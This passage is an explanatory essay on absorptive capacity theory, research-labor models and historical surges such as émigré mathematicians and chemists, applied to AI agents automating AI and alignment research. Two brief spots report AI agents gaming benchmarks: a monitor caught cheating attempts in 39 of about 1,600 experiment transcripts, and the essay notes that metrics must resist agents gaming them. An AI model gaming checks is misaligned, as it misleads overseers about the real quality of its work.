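# Absorptive capacity and historical surges in research labor as precedents for AI research labor

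## What does absorbing a surge in research labor mean?

Research labor is the work of producing, checking and combining research, whether people or machines do it. Laboratories and scientific fields usually add to it slowly, by training students, hiring a few people a year and letting newcomers learn from experienced colleagues. Occasionally a war, a new machine or a sudden release of results causes a surge, which is an increase in research labor, capability or output too fast for an institution's usual growth to match. What the institution gains depends partly on its absorptive capacity, which the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined in 1990 as the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it.

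Suppose a laboratory could suddenly run the equivalent of several thousand extra researchers. They would bring almost none of what the laboratory needs to make use of their work. It would need problems described clearly enough for a newcomer to start on, equipment, some way to tell good results from bad ones, and people who could fit the good results together. Somebody with authority would then have to change a plan, a product or a theory in response to the results.

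### Why the question arises now

AI developers plan to hand much of their research to AI research agents, systems that carry out research tasks over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. However, an hour of agent running time may not accomplish the same amount as an hour of human work.

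OpenAI expects the same systems to do alignment research. Fortune (2026) describes alignment as ensuring that AI models follow human intentions and values. Alignment research is the study of how to do that and how to tell whether it has worked. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research (experiments on questions such as which training methods reduce deception), conceptual research (working out what developers should aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned, such as auditing its training data.

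Agents can already do some of the empirical work. In August 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which its model Claude worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a model and tested it. It found fixes for all ten that improved the target benchmarks without lowering the general capabilities the company measured. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results, which gave Claude an advantage in the comparison.

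The argument for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI labor speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on scarce human researchers, those researchers probably won't have enough time. But he also thinks automation could fail even with capable agents, for example because there is too little time, data, compute or staff.

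A member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reaches a similar view in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post about running many thousands of human-level AI researchers in parallel. The post recommends writing up well-scoped projects in advance, along with metrics that can distinguish among thousands of proposals when people have little time to understand any of them. Those metrics would also have to withstand agents trying to game them. Improving physical security and changing an organization's habits can each take months or years, and faster thinking would do little to speed them up.

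### More people, a new capability, or a flood of results

The most familiar kind of surge is an increase in staff. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center of the Second World War, took in thousands of people within a few years. New staff need training, supervision and workspace, but they can also ask questions, notice when an instruction makes no sense, and eventually train later recruits.

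The electronic computer brought a surge of capability by making calculation much cheaper, but it left the rest of the laboratory's work unchanged. Scientists had to work out which questions had become worth asking, and laboratories needed people who could program.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, produced a surge of finished results. By 2022 biologists could look up a predicted structure for nearly every catalogued protein, including many that nobody had asked about. With the predictions made, biologists still had to judge which ones to trust and find uses for them.

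AI research agents combine all of these. A manager can assign tasks to them, as with new staff. A better model can improve every copy at once, as a faster computer would, and the agents can produce finished results in bulk. During OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, staff moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through the effort, roughly as if an entire workforce had become more skilled between shifts. No human institution has had to absorb this combination, though many have absorbed parts of it.

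### The chain from problem to use

Whatever form a surge takes, research passes through the same six steps before anyone benefits from it:

1. Choosing problems, which includes deciding what to drop.
2. Splitting a problem into tasks. Decomposition, in the useful sense, yields pieces that others can do without understanding the whole.
3. Doing the work: the experiment, calculation, code or proof.
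4. Checking whether the result is right, and whether it answers the question.
5. Combining results into something larger, such as a theory, a map or a working system.
6. Acting on them.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI company differently, into six categories (deciding, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating) and more than sixty tasks. That scheme suits a single company. The chain above makes checking and acting separate steps because in many historical cases different people did them, sometimes in a different institution from the one that did the work.

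OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a very large run in enough detail to follow it along the chain. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit. Staff first targeted all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, then focused mainly on Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. They split the problem by giving separate groups of agents different versions of it, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. Staff began combining the groups' work early, using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The agents reached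 their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. It took another 17 hours to convert the solution into a machine-checked proof, written in the formal language Lean so that a program can verify every step.

Checking therefore took about a sixth of the total time, and a machine did it. This is an unusually favorable case. Carlsmith ranks research by how easily people can evaluate it. Tasks with a clear number to improve are easiest, ordinary experimental science and mathematics come next, and conceptual work, where people can only judge an argument by thinking it through, is hardest. Alignment research includes all three kinds. Even when a benchmark provides the number, somebody has to check how an agent reached it. When Anthropic had a model monitor about 1,600 transcripts from its alignment experiment, the monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

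A result can also pass its test and then fail in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

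### A bottleneck in numbers

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole chain. Suppose a laboratory can produce ten results a week, and its senior staff can check twelve, combine twenty and act on thirty. If it never runs short of good problems or well-defined tasks, its weekly output is ten, the smallest of these capacities, and producing results is the bottleneck.

| Situation | Doing | Checking | Combining | Acting | Weekly output | Bottleneck |
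|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Doing |
| Production rises tenfold | 100 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 12 | Checking |
| Checking doubles | 100 | 24 | 20 | 30 | 20 | Combining |
| Combining doubles as well | 100 | 24 | 40 | 30 | 24 | Checking |

Producing ten times as many results raises output by only a fifth, to 12 a week. The other 88 results join a backlog, which reaches 880 after ten weeks, enough to occupy the checkers for more than a year. Doubling review capacity (how much submitted work qualified people or tools can check in a given time) raises output to 20 rather than 24, because combining has become the bottleneck. Doubling review capacity a second time would gain nothing at that point. If the capacity for combining results doubles instead, checking becomes the limit again.

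This arithmetic generously treats all results as equally good. Suppose half of the original ten results were sound, giving the laboratory five sound results a week. If only three in ten of the new results are sound and the staff check twelve at random, they will find between three and four sound ones on average, which leaves the laboratory worse off than before the surge. But the pile contains about thirty sound results, and a quick, perfectly accurate way of ranking it would let the staff use all twelve checks on those. Sorting can therefore be more useful than producing more results. The laboratory could also use everything without checking, but then seven in ten of the results it relied on would be wrong.

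A related rule, Amdahl's law from computer science, applies to the time a single project takes. If a share f of the original time cannot shrink and the rest of the work runs s times as fast, the whole project runs 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast. For example, if human judgment takes up a fifth of a project's original time and agents do the rest ten times as fast, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise that to five. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the same logic to model work with AI. In its model, the part that does not speed up is the share of decisions that are new to the agent and so need a person.

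Anthropic has already had something like the invented laboratory's trouble. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This suggests that AI can increase review capacity too, but not enough to replace other checks. In computer security, the main difficulty has shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project.

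Other sciences have slow steps that an AI company can mostly avoid. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points to legal agreements between universities, approvals to use protected genomic data, and the months it can take to find willing peer reviewers.

Experts disagree about how long such limits last. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where some participants expected faster progress to remove each bottleneck soon after it appeared. Others expected certain tasks to resist automation and slow overall progress, or expected people to keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the dispute in advance, since a bottleneck that nobody has observed may not exist or may not have taken effect yet. While ten results a week came in at the invented laboratory, nobody there had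 reason to notice that the checkers would be overwhelmed at thirteen.

### What historical cases can show

One way to look for hidden limits is to ask people to imagine the surge. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews in which AI researchers estimated how much sooner one of their own past projects would have finished with abundant AI workers, each thirty times faster than a person. Another way is to forecast directly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, guesses that integration delays, the cost of safety measures and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might cancel half the benefit of faster AI. Both methods rely on people foreseeing the limits.

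Because historical surges have already happened, their records may show where the work piled up. The most useful cases are those in which the increase clearly exceeded normal growth and the records cover both how many people or machines did the work and what became of it. The cases chosen here range from offices of human computers, who did calculations by hand, to AlphaFold and today's machine-written papers, and include surges of people, capability and results. They also include failures of absorption, such as journals with too few reviewers for their submissions and organizations that turned away useful outside work. Without these failures, the sample would lean heavily toward famous successes, which tend to leave better records than projects that came to nothing.

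Even so, a single case is weak evidence about causes. A wartime laboratory usually got money, urgent aims, talented recruits and new management methods at about the same time, so we cannot tell from its success which of them mattered most. A single case can show that a given arrangement was possible, in what order the bottlenecks appeared and how long people took to clear them. Estimating how much extra research an added researcher leads to requires comparing similar groups that did and did not receive newcomers.

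A case's relevance to AI also depends on what caused its bottleneck. Software agents need no housing, and each new copy starts with the same knowledge as the last, so delays from lodging and basic training are weak precedents for AI. Delays in checking results, combining them and persuading someone to act are more likely to recur. These are also the delays people mean when they argue that institutions will limit automated alignment research more than the agents' intelligence will.

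## What does absorptive capacity theory say?

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm can use other people's findings only if it already knows a good deal about the subject, and that it learns much of this by doing its own research. Economists had long assumed that rivals could use a firm's discovery at almost no cost once the news got out, but Cohen and Levinthal argued that the rivals have to pay for research too. They were writing about companies that learn from competitors, suppliers and universities. Whether their reasoning also holds for a laboratory whose own AI systems produce a very large amount of research depends on the details of the theory.

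### Prior knowledge

The theory starts from the psychology of memory. People store new facts by connecting them to what they already know, so someone who knows more about a subject gets more from the next paper on it. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively, partly because they better understood the ideas behind programming. But the psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that when learners stop practicing one kind of problem before they have mastered it, little carries over to the next kind.

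Expertise therefore changes slowly, and people find it hardest to learn in fields far from their own. A firm that cannot predict where the next useful idea will come from benefits from staff with varied backgrounds, because someone is more likely to already know something related to it.

A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities. It also depends heavily on how information moves between departments and on whether people know which colleagues could help with a problem or use a finding. For example, a chemist may understand a new result, but the firm gains nothing until the chemist's explanation reaches an engineer who can change the production process.

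### Shared language and gatekeepers

Colleagues who share a specialized vocabulary can explain things to each other quickly. But if they all know the same things, none of them may be able to follow work from elsewhere, and the group can develop not-invented-here syndrome, a bias against outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal recommend partial overlap, so that people understand each other but still have different knowledge to share. They point to Japanese firms that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years. The length of these postings suggests to them that superficial familiarity with another department's work is not enough.

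When most of a firm's staff find outside work hard to follow, some people tend to become gatekeepers, who follow it and translate it for their colleagues. A firm that relies on one or two gatekeepers still needs their colleagues to have enough background to understand the translation. When change is rapid and uncertain, nobody can tell in advance which part of the firm could use a given piece of news, so a single gatekeeper has to guess where to send it. Under those conditions, Cohen and Levinthal favor exposing a fairly broad range of staff directly to outside work.

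### Why firms cannot simply buy it

Cohen and Levinthal expect a firm that lacks absorptive capacity to have limited success with hiring experts, paying consultants or acquiring another company when the new knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other activities. The people who integrate that knowledge must know both their field and the firm's particular needs, procedures and outside relationships. Much of what they must know about the firm is tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and find it hard to write down. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff, especially those working on products and manufacturing processes. AT&T kept Bell Labs inside the company partly so that its researchers would know the telephone system's problems at first hand, and NASA later gained similar knowledge from its in-house engineers.

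Because old knowledge helps people acquire new knowledge, early investment makes later investment cheaper. It also improves a firm's forecasts, since experts can see what a minor advance may lead to. Without that investment, managers miss the early signs that a field is becoming important, so they see no reason to invest. By the time they notice, catching up has become expensive. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new information from it, however valuable. When calculators changed from electromechanical to electronic parts, for example, a number of manufacturers left the industry.

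Lockout can result from decisions not to invest that each look reasonable given what the firm knows, because a firm needs some absorptive capacity before it can judge how much the capacity is worth. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply the idea to whole countries. Those near the technological frontier benefit from further advances, while those with little capacity fall further behind. If capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not strengthen the incentive to build capacity, so an unprepared institution might not respond to a surge in research labor by preparing for it.

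### The model and a worked example

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already turned the central idea into a formal model. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates its main equation, which, with all the rivals' research added together, is:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

- z is the new knowledge that the firm gains in a given period.
- M is the firm's investment in its own research.
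- R is the total research investment of its rivals.
- θ (theta) is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 to 1.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is the fraction of all this outside knowledge that the firm can take in and use, also from 0 to 1. This is its absorptive capacity.

The fraction γ rises with the firm's own research, though each additional unit raises it by less, and falls as the outside knowledge becomes harder to learn. The original model gives no specific formula for γ. Dreyfus uses one that is convenient for an example, γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), where d is difficulty and e is about 2.718. Suppose rivals do 100 units of research, 40% of it leaks out, and universities and government laboratories supply another 60 units. That makes 100 units of outside knowledge available to the firm.

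| Difficulty of learning | Absorbed if M = 10 | Total gain (z) | Absorbed if M = 20 | Total gain (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = 5) | 86% | 96 | 98% | 118 |
| Hard (d = 20) | 39% | 49 | 63% | 83 |
| Very hard (d = 80) | 12% | 22 | 22% | 42 |

In the middle row, ten extra units of the firm's own research raise its total gain by 34 units. Ten of these are the research itself, and the other 24 come from making better use of everyone else's. A firm that did no research would gain nothing, even with a thousand units of outside knowledge. This helps explain why companies pay for basic research whose results soon become public. Doing the research prepares them to use related findings quickly.

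The theory also implies that leaks of knowledge between rival firms can increase a firm's incentive to do research. A firm has less reason to make discoveries if its rivals can copy them, but leaks from rivals give it a reason to do research so that it can learn from them. The second effect can be larger when learning is hard and the rivals' progress does the firm little harm.

In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) raise two objections to the model. Cohen and Levinthal assume that the harder the knowledge is to learn, the more an extra unit of research adds to absorptive capacity. This is plausible for fairly easy subjects, but if outside knowledge is almost impossible to absorb, a little more research will barely help. In the table, which uses Dreyfus's formula, ten extra units of research raise the absorbed fraction by 12 percentage points when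 learning is easy, 24 when it is hard and only 10 when it is very hard.

The other objection, which matters more for surges, is that γ in the original model does not depend on how much outside knowledge there is. The firm in the middle row that absorbs 39% of 100 units would also absorb 39% of 1,000 with the same staff. Leahy and Neary describe an alternative, due to Kamien and Zang, in which usable outside research equals (1 − k) × own^k × outside^(1 − k), where k runs from 0, when absorption takes no effort, to 1, when it is impossible. With k at 0.5 and ten units of its own research, a firm can use about 16 of 100 outside units and 50 of 1,000. Outside research grows tenfold, but the amount the firm can use only about triples, and the unused remainder grows from 84 units to 950. This version seems a better guide to surges, although it too leaves out the possibility that some of the results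 are wrong.

### The evidence from 1,719 business units

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on American manufacturing, using Federal Trade Commission records of research spending from 1975 to 1977. The records covered 1,719 business units across 318 firms and 151 lines of business. They also used an earlier survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven sciences were to technical progress in each line of business and how important various outside sources of knowledge were.

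They had no direct measure of how hard the knowledge was to learn, so they assumed that the four basic sciences (biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics) were harder for a firm to use than the seven applied ones, because researchers in basic science do not aim their work at a firm's needs. If the theory is right, a firm should increase its research spending more in response to relevant basic science than to relevant applied science.

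The results fit this. In one of Cohen and Levinthal's three statistical methods, a one-point higher rating for a basic science went with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales, while the same increase for an applied science went with spending that was lower by about 0.08% of sales. The difference between basic and applied sciences was statistically significant under all three methods. Computer science behaved more like a basic science, which Cohen and Levinthal attributed to its rapid progress, since a firm needs more staff to keep up with a faster-moving field. Knowledge from universities went with the most research spending, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, as they had predicted, though not every gap was statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more knowledge leaked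 between competitors, but this result was weaker under one of the methods.

This is good evidence that firms spend as if learning mattered to them, but weaker evidence that the spending helped them learn, since nobody measured what the firms absorbed. Leahy and Neary consider a later study by Wakelin perhaps the most persuasive. It used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, then another to show that the innovators' exports responded more to research done elsewhere.

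### Revisions and the trouble with measurement

Zahra and George (2002), in *Absorptive capacity*, distinguished a firm's potential capacity to acquire and understand outside knowledge from its realized capacity to combine that knowledge with what it already knows and use it. A company with an excellent library and a well-read research staff could have high potential capacity but very little realized capacity.

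Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin objected in 2007 that this revision had dropped Cohen and Levinthal's first step, recognizing that outside knowledge is valuable. Zahra and George also had people first assimilate new knowledge and then transform it, whereas Todorova and Durisin treated these as alternatives. In Todorova and Durisin's account, people assimilate an idea that fits their existing way of thinking, and have to change their way of thinking when it does not fit. In a surge of results, more reading time may be enough for those that fit an accepted theory, but it will not necessarily persuade anyone to give up the theory when results conflict with it.

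Other researchers studied pairs of firms instead of single firms. A firm may learn easily from one partner and hardly at all from another, depending on how much basic knowledge and how many working practices the two share. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, review this work and complain that researchers have neglected causes of absorptive capacity that managers can change, such as organizational structure and reward systems. They add that little is known about what happens to it when staff leave.

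By then the term had become very popular, which caused problems. Lane, Koka and Pathak, in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, analyzed 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers had reified the concept, meaning that they took it for granted as a thing firms have, without stating their assumptions or examining the process it was supposed to describe. Many studies used research spending as a proxy for it. Spending is easy to find in company accounts, but two firms with equal budgets may differ greatly in how much their employees read outside work or act on it.

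Reviews that pool many studies find that absorptive capacity is associated with better results. Zou, Ertug and George, in *The capacity to innovate*, combined 241 studies and found that it strongly predicted innovation and knowledge transfer, which fully accounted for its link to financial performance. However, the strength of the relationship varies widely. Indriartiningtias (2015), in *Studi Meta Analisis Mengenai Absorbtive Capacity dan Inovasi*, surveyed 34 studies whose correlations between absorptive capacity and innovation ranged from slightly negative (−0.08) to fairly strong (0.64).

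Part of this variation probably comes from differences in how studies measure absorptive capacity. *In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) distinguished a firm's investment in building knowledge, the knowledge it already holds, and its internal practices for spreading knowledge. Researchers used investment most often, but it had the smallest average effect of the three. A large research budget is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is ready for a surge. *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment*, a meta-analysis of how the effect varies with context, found that the average effect was, surprisingly, twice as large in services and low-technology manufacturing as in high-technology industries, the ones most like an AI laboratory.

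### Does the theory cover added labor?

Some recent work applies the theory to AI in the traditional way, by asking who can use knowledge about AI. *The network advantage* (2026) uses the theory to explain why privately owned Chinese firms turned AI research from other regions into local innovation more consistently than foreign-owned ones. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) examines 12.8 million papers outside computer science from 360 institutions. Papers that cited at least one work on AI received about 6% more citations over five years than similar papers that cited none. Institutions of middling strength in AI gained the most, proportionally, from drawing on AI research. Tan and colleagues suggest that these institutions know enough to use the research while staying close to the problems of other fields. That would fit Cohen and Levinthal's warning about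 too much shared knowledge. However, citations are a rough measure of value, and even the weakest institutions in the sample had a record in AI research.

Added labor differs because AI research agents work for the laboratory, though they can still be unfamiliar with it. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) compares software agents to newly hired engineers who have the technical skill but do not know the company. An agent breaks an unwritten rule, somebody corrects it, and then it breaks another. Each correction also takes up part of the limited amount of text the agent can consider at once, which can make its later work worse. Senior engineers end up supplying the missing knowledge by hand. They are often the people best able to check the results, so review capacity shrinks just as there is more to review.

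Bakal's remedy is to write the knowledge down in small packages that tell an agent what to do, which tools to use and which limits to respect. Yahoo, where Bakal works, deployed 87 of them, and 67 engineers who answered a survey estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. Other evidence that Bakal cites is mixed. In one study, files of instructions for agents cut running time by 28%, but in another, such files lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. Still, agents weaken the claim that nobody can buy and quickly integrate this kind of knowledge. Each human recruit has to learn the company separately, whereas every copy of an agent can immediately read a good description. Tacit knowledge remains a problem, because someone has to put it into words first.

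Even if the agents have help, the laboratory's staff may not be able to absorb what they produce. In the model, the laboratory's gain depends on whether the agents' work counts as its own research or as outside knowledge. The firm in the middle row of the table does 10 units of research and gains 49 in total. If agents add 90 units that count as the firm's own research, its total gain rises to about 199. If the staff have to learn the agents' results as they would learn a rival's, the 90 units count as outside knowledge and the total gain is about 85. If the firm then halves its own research because the agents seem to have the subject covered, the total falls to about 47, slightly less than it was without them.

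For the human staff, treating the agents as outsiders seems more accurate. In the theory, a firm's own research improves its absorptive capacity because the people doing it learn from it, and people who receive a finished result miss most of that experience. Cohen and Levinthal apply the same reasoning inside the firm, where they expect more trouble when one department simply hands a design to another than when the two work closely together.

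But agents' work may be much easier to learn than a rival's. The laboratory chooses the tasks, so the results are relevant to its needs, and the agents can record every step and answer questions about it. If this lowered the difficulty of all the outside knowledge from 20 to 5, even the firm that had halved its own research would gain about 125. However, agents also work fast and build on each other's findings, and Cohen and Levinthal expect both to make a field harder to follow. The numbers are invented, so they don't show which effect is larger.

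Agents can also do some of the absorbing themselves. The coding agent that shared insights between groups in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run worked much like a gatekeeper. This may work well while the research stays among agents. But people who have to decide whether to rely on a result need enough knowledge to recognize a good one, and they may gradually lose that knowledge if they stop doing such research. That would be a form of lockout, and the staff might not notice it because they would need the lost expertise to see the problem.

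## How much more research do added researchers produce?

Economists usually assume that adding researchers produces more new ideas but with diminishing returns, because some newcomers repeat what others are already doing. A standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s, is:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- L is the amount of research labor.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. At 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. The further it falls below 1, the more their efforts overlap.
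- A is the stock of existing ideas.
- φ (phi) is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make new ones harder, for instance because people have already found the easy ones.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

| Duplication exponent (λ) | Ideas from 10 times the researchers | Ideas from 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
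| 1 | 10 times as many | 100 times as many | 2 times as many |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 4 times |

Nobody knows the exponent on research labor precisely. Research labor and the stock of ideas have mostly grown together, so the same history could reflect heavily duplicated research or ideas that are getting harder to find. The form of the equation is also doubtful. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* notes that Jones himself wrote in 2005 that economists had little reason to believe that form was correct.

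The exponent also applies only to researchers who work in parallel. Making the same researchers ten times faster should waste less effort, because each can learn from one result before starting on the next. AI research agents could increase both the number of researchers and their speed, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how much research they will add.

### Training and management

Newcomers also take up other people's time. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim that became known as Brooks's law. Part of the reason is communication. If everyone on a team of n people has to talk to everyone else, the team has n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain. Ten people have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950, or 110 times as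 many.

A manager can avoid most of these links by splitting the hundred people into ten groups and having one person in each group talk to the other groups. That leaves 495 links. But this works only if the project also divides neatly into ten parts, and it makes the whole project depend on the ten people who connect the groups.

The other part is training. Suppose ten programmers have six weeks of work left and their manager adds five more. For four weeks, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one experienced programmer's time, so the team completes 30 person-weeks of work instead of 40. All fifteen programmers then finish the remaining 30 person-weeks in two weeks, and the project takes six weeks, as it would have without the newcomers. They would have delayed the project if less work had been left, and would have shortened it by two weeks if twelve weeks of work had been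 left.

The economist Edith Penrose made a related argument about whole firms in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). To expand, a firm needs managers who know its business and are used to working with each other. It cannot hire people who already have that experience, so its current managers have to train new ones while they run the firm and plan the expansion. Penrose concluded that this limits how fast a firm can grow but not how large it can eventually become, since the new managers can later train others. If every experienced manager could train one more each year, tenfold growth would take a little over three years. With AI agents, a laboratory's research labor could now grow tenfold much sooner, so either the agents would have to do much of the managing or most of them would work with little supervision.

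### Mathematicians who displaced others

The best evidence on sudden increases in the number of researchers comes from migrations that had nothing to do with demand for researchers. For decades the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialize in different subjects. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. These 336 increased the number of mathematicians there by only about 1%, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, while the Americans averaged about 7.

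Borjas and Doran compared Americans who had worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with Americans who had not, before and after 1992. They estimated that an American whose subjects overlapped completely with the Soviets' published about 2.2 fewer papers over the next 17 years, a loss of around a third of the average American's output. The most exposed quarter of American mathematicians published about 4,020 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, compared with about 5,060 predicted from their earlier careers. The émigrés' papers roughly filled the gap. The émigrés and the Americans who had been active before 1990 together published 9,245 papers a year, compared with a predicted 9,482 without the migration, and the difference was not statistically significant.

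This happened even though the Americans learned from the newcomers. A Soviet visitor helped Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. After 1990, Americans also gave papers from the Soviet period about 40% more of their citations than the earlier trend implied.

But the universities had few additional jobs to offer. At the 82 leading mathematics departments, full-time faculty fell from 3,740 to 3,613 between the 1990–91 and 1994–95 academic years. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help fund bringing in Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. Young Americans in the affected subjects became much more likely to stop publishing. Borjas and Doran also found larger losses in countries that received more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians competed more in international journals. They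 suggest that attention may also be scarce, since new work joins a field's shared knowledge only if leading researchers take the time to study it.

A count of papers may understate what mathematics gained, because when journals have little spare space, better papers replace weaker ones and the total stays the same. Citations were slightly above the prediction once Borjas and Doran included the émigrés, though again the difference was not statistically significant.

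### Chemists who brought others in

American invention benefited from the expulsion of scientists from Nazi Germany. Between 1933 and 1941, German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, most because they were Jewish, and 26 of those dismissed later worked in the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, examined American patents in 166 technical classes. The émigrés held patents in 60 of these classes, and other German chemists held patents in the rest. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others, excluding the émigrés' own patents.

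The émigrés might have chosen subjects that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to consider American prospects, and found an increase of 71%. The evidence is weaker when the analysis allows each class its own earlier trend, because many of the estimates for individual years are then no longer statistically significant. The 26 professors were also part of a wider emigration that included at least 34 younger chemists, so they probably did not cause the whole increase.

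The growth came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' classes, while those already working in them did not become more productive. The number of American inventors entering these classes rose by about 35% relative to the other classes, and roughly three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Some learned directly from the émigrés. The 47 people who shared patents with émigrés had 8 patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' classes. The effects took time to build, and Moser and colleagues found that they were largest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

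In both cases, the typical established researcher in the newcomers' subjects gained little or nothing. The cases differed in whether more people could join. A mathematician needed one of a nearly fixed number of university posts. The number of patents isn't fixed, and a company like Eastman Kodak, where the émigré Arnold Weissberger worked, can hire more chemists if a new line of work is profitable. There may also have been more left to find in the émigrés' patent classes, which started with relatively few American patents, about 149 a year each compared with 218 in the others.

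The real contrast is somewhat smaller than the studies suggest, because they count different things. Borjas and Doran's totals leave out Americans who began publishing after 1989, and such newcomers account for most of the growth in chemistry. But their other evidence gives little reason to think the totals missed a large increase in mathematics. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. The émigrés' own students did unusually well, but the much larger group of students taught by Americans who worked on Soviet-style subjects did worse.

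If this explanation is right, the effect of AI research labor on human researchers will depend on which resources a laboratory holds fixed. When AI agents and staff compete for the same computing budget and few projects, the agents could displace people without adding much to total research output.

### Money that arrived too fast

A government can also try to create a surge by funding research. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government roughly doubled the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 76% increase after inflation. The budget then stagnated, and its real value fell 6.6% between 2004 and 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. American biomedical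 publications kept growing at a steady rate, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific papers. They could not rule out that the money led to more or better science, because they did not know what would have happened without it.

They blame the speed of the increase for much of the trouble. They assume that setting up five new laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one, which would make gradual growth less disruptive overall. A fast expansion also trains people for jobs that will not exist. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists, of whom 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 scientists in five equal yearly steps, it must take in 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that it needs only 100 a year, so recruitment falls by about two thirds even though the number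 of scientists stays the same.

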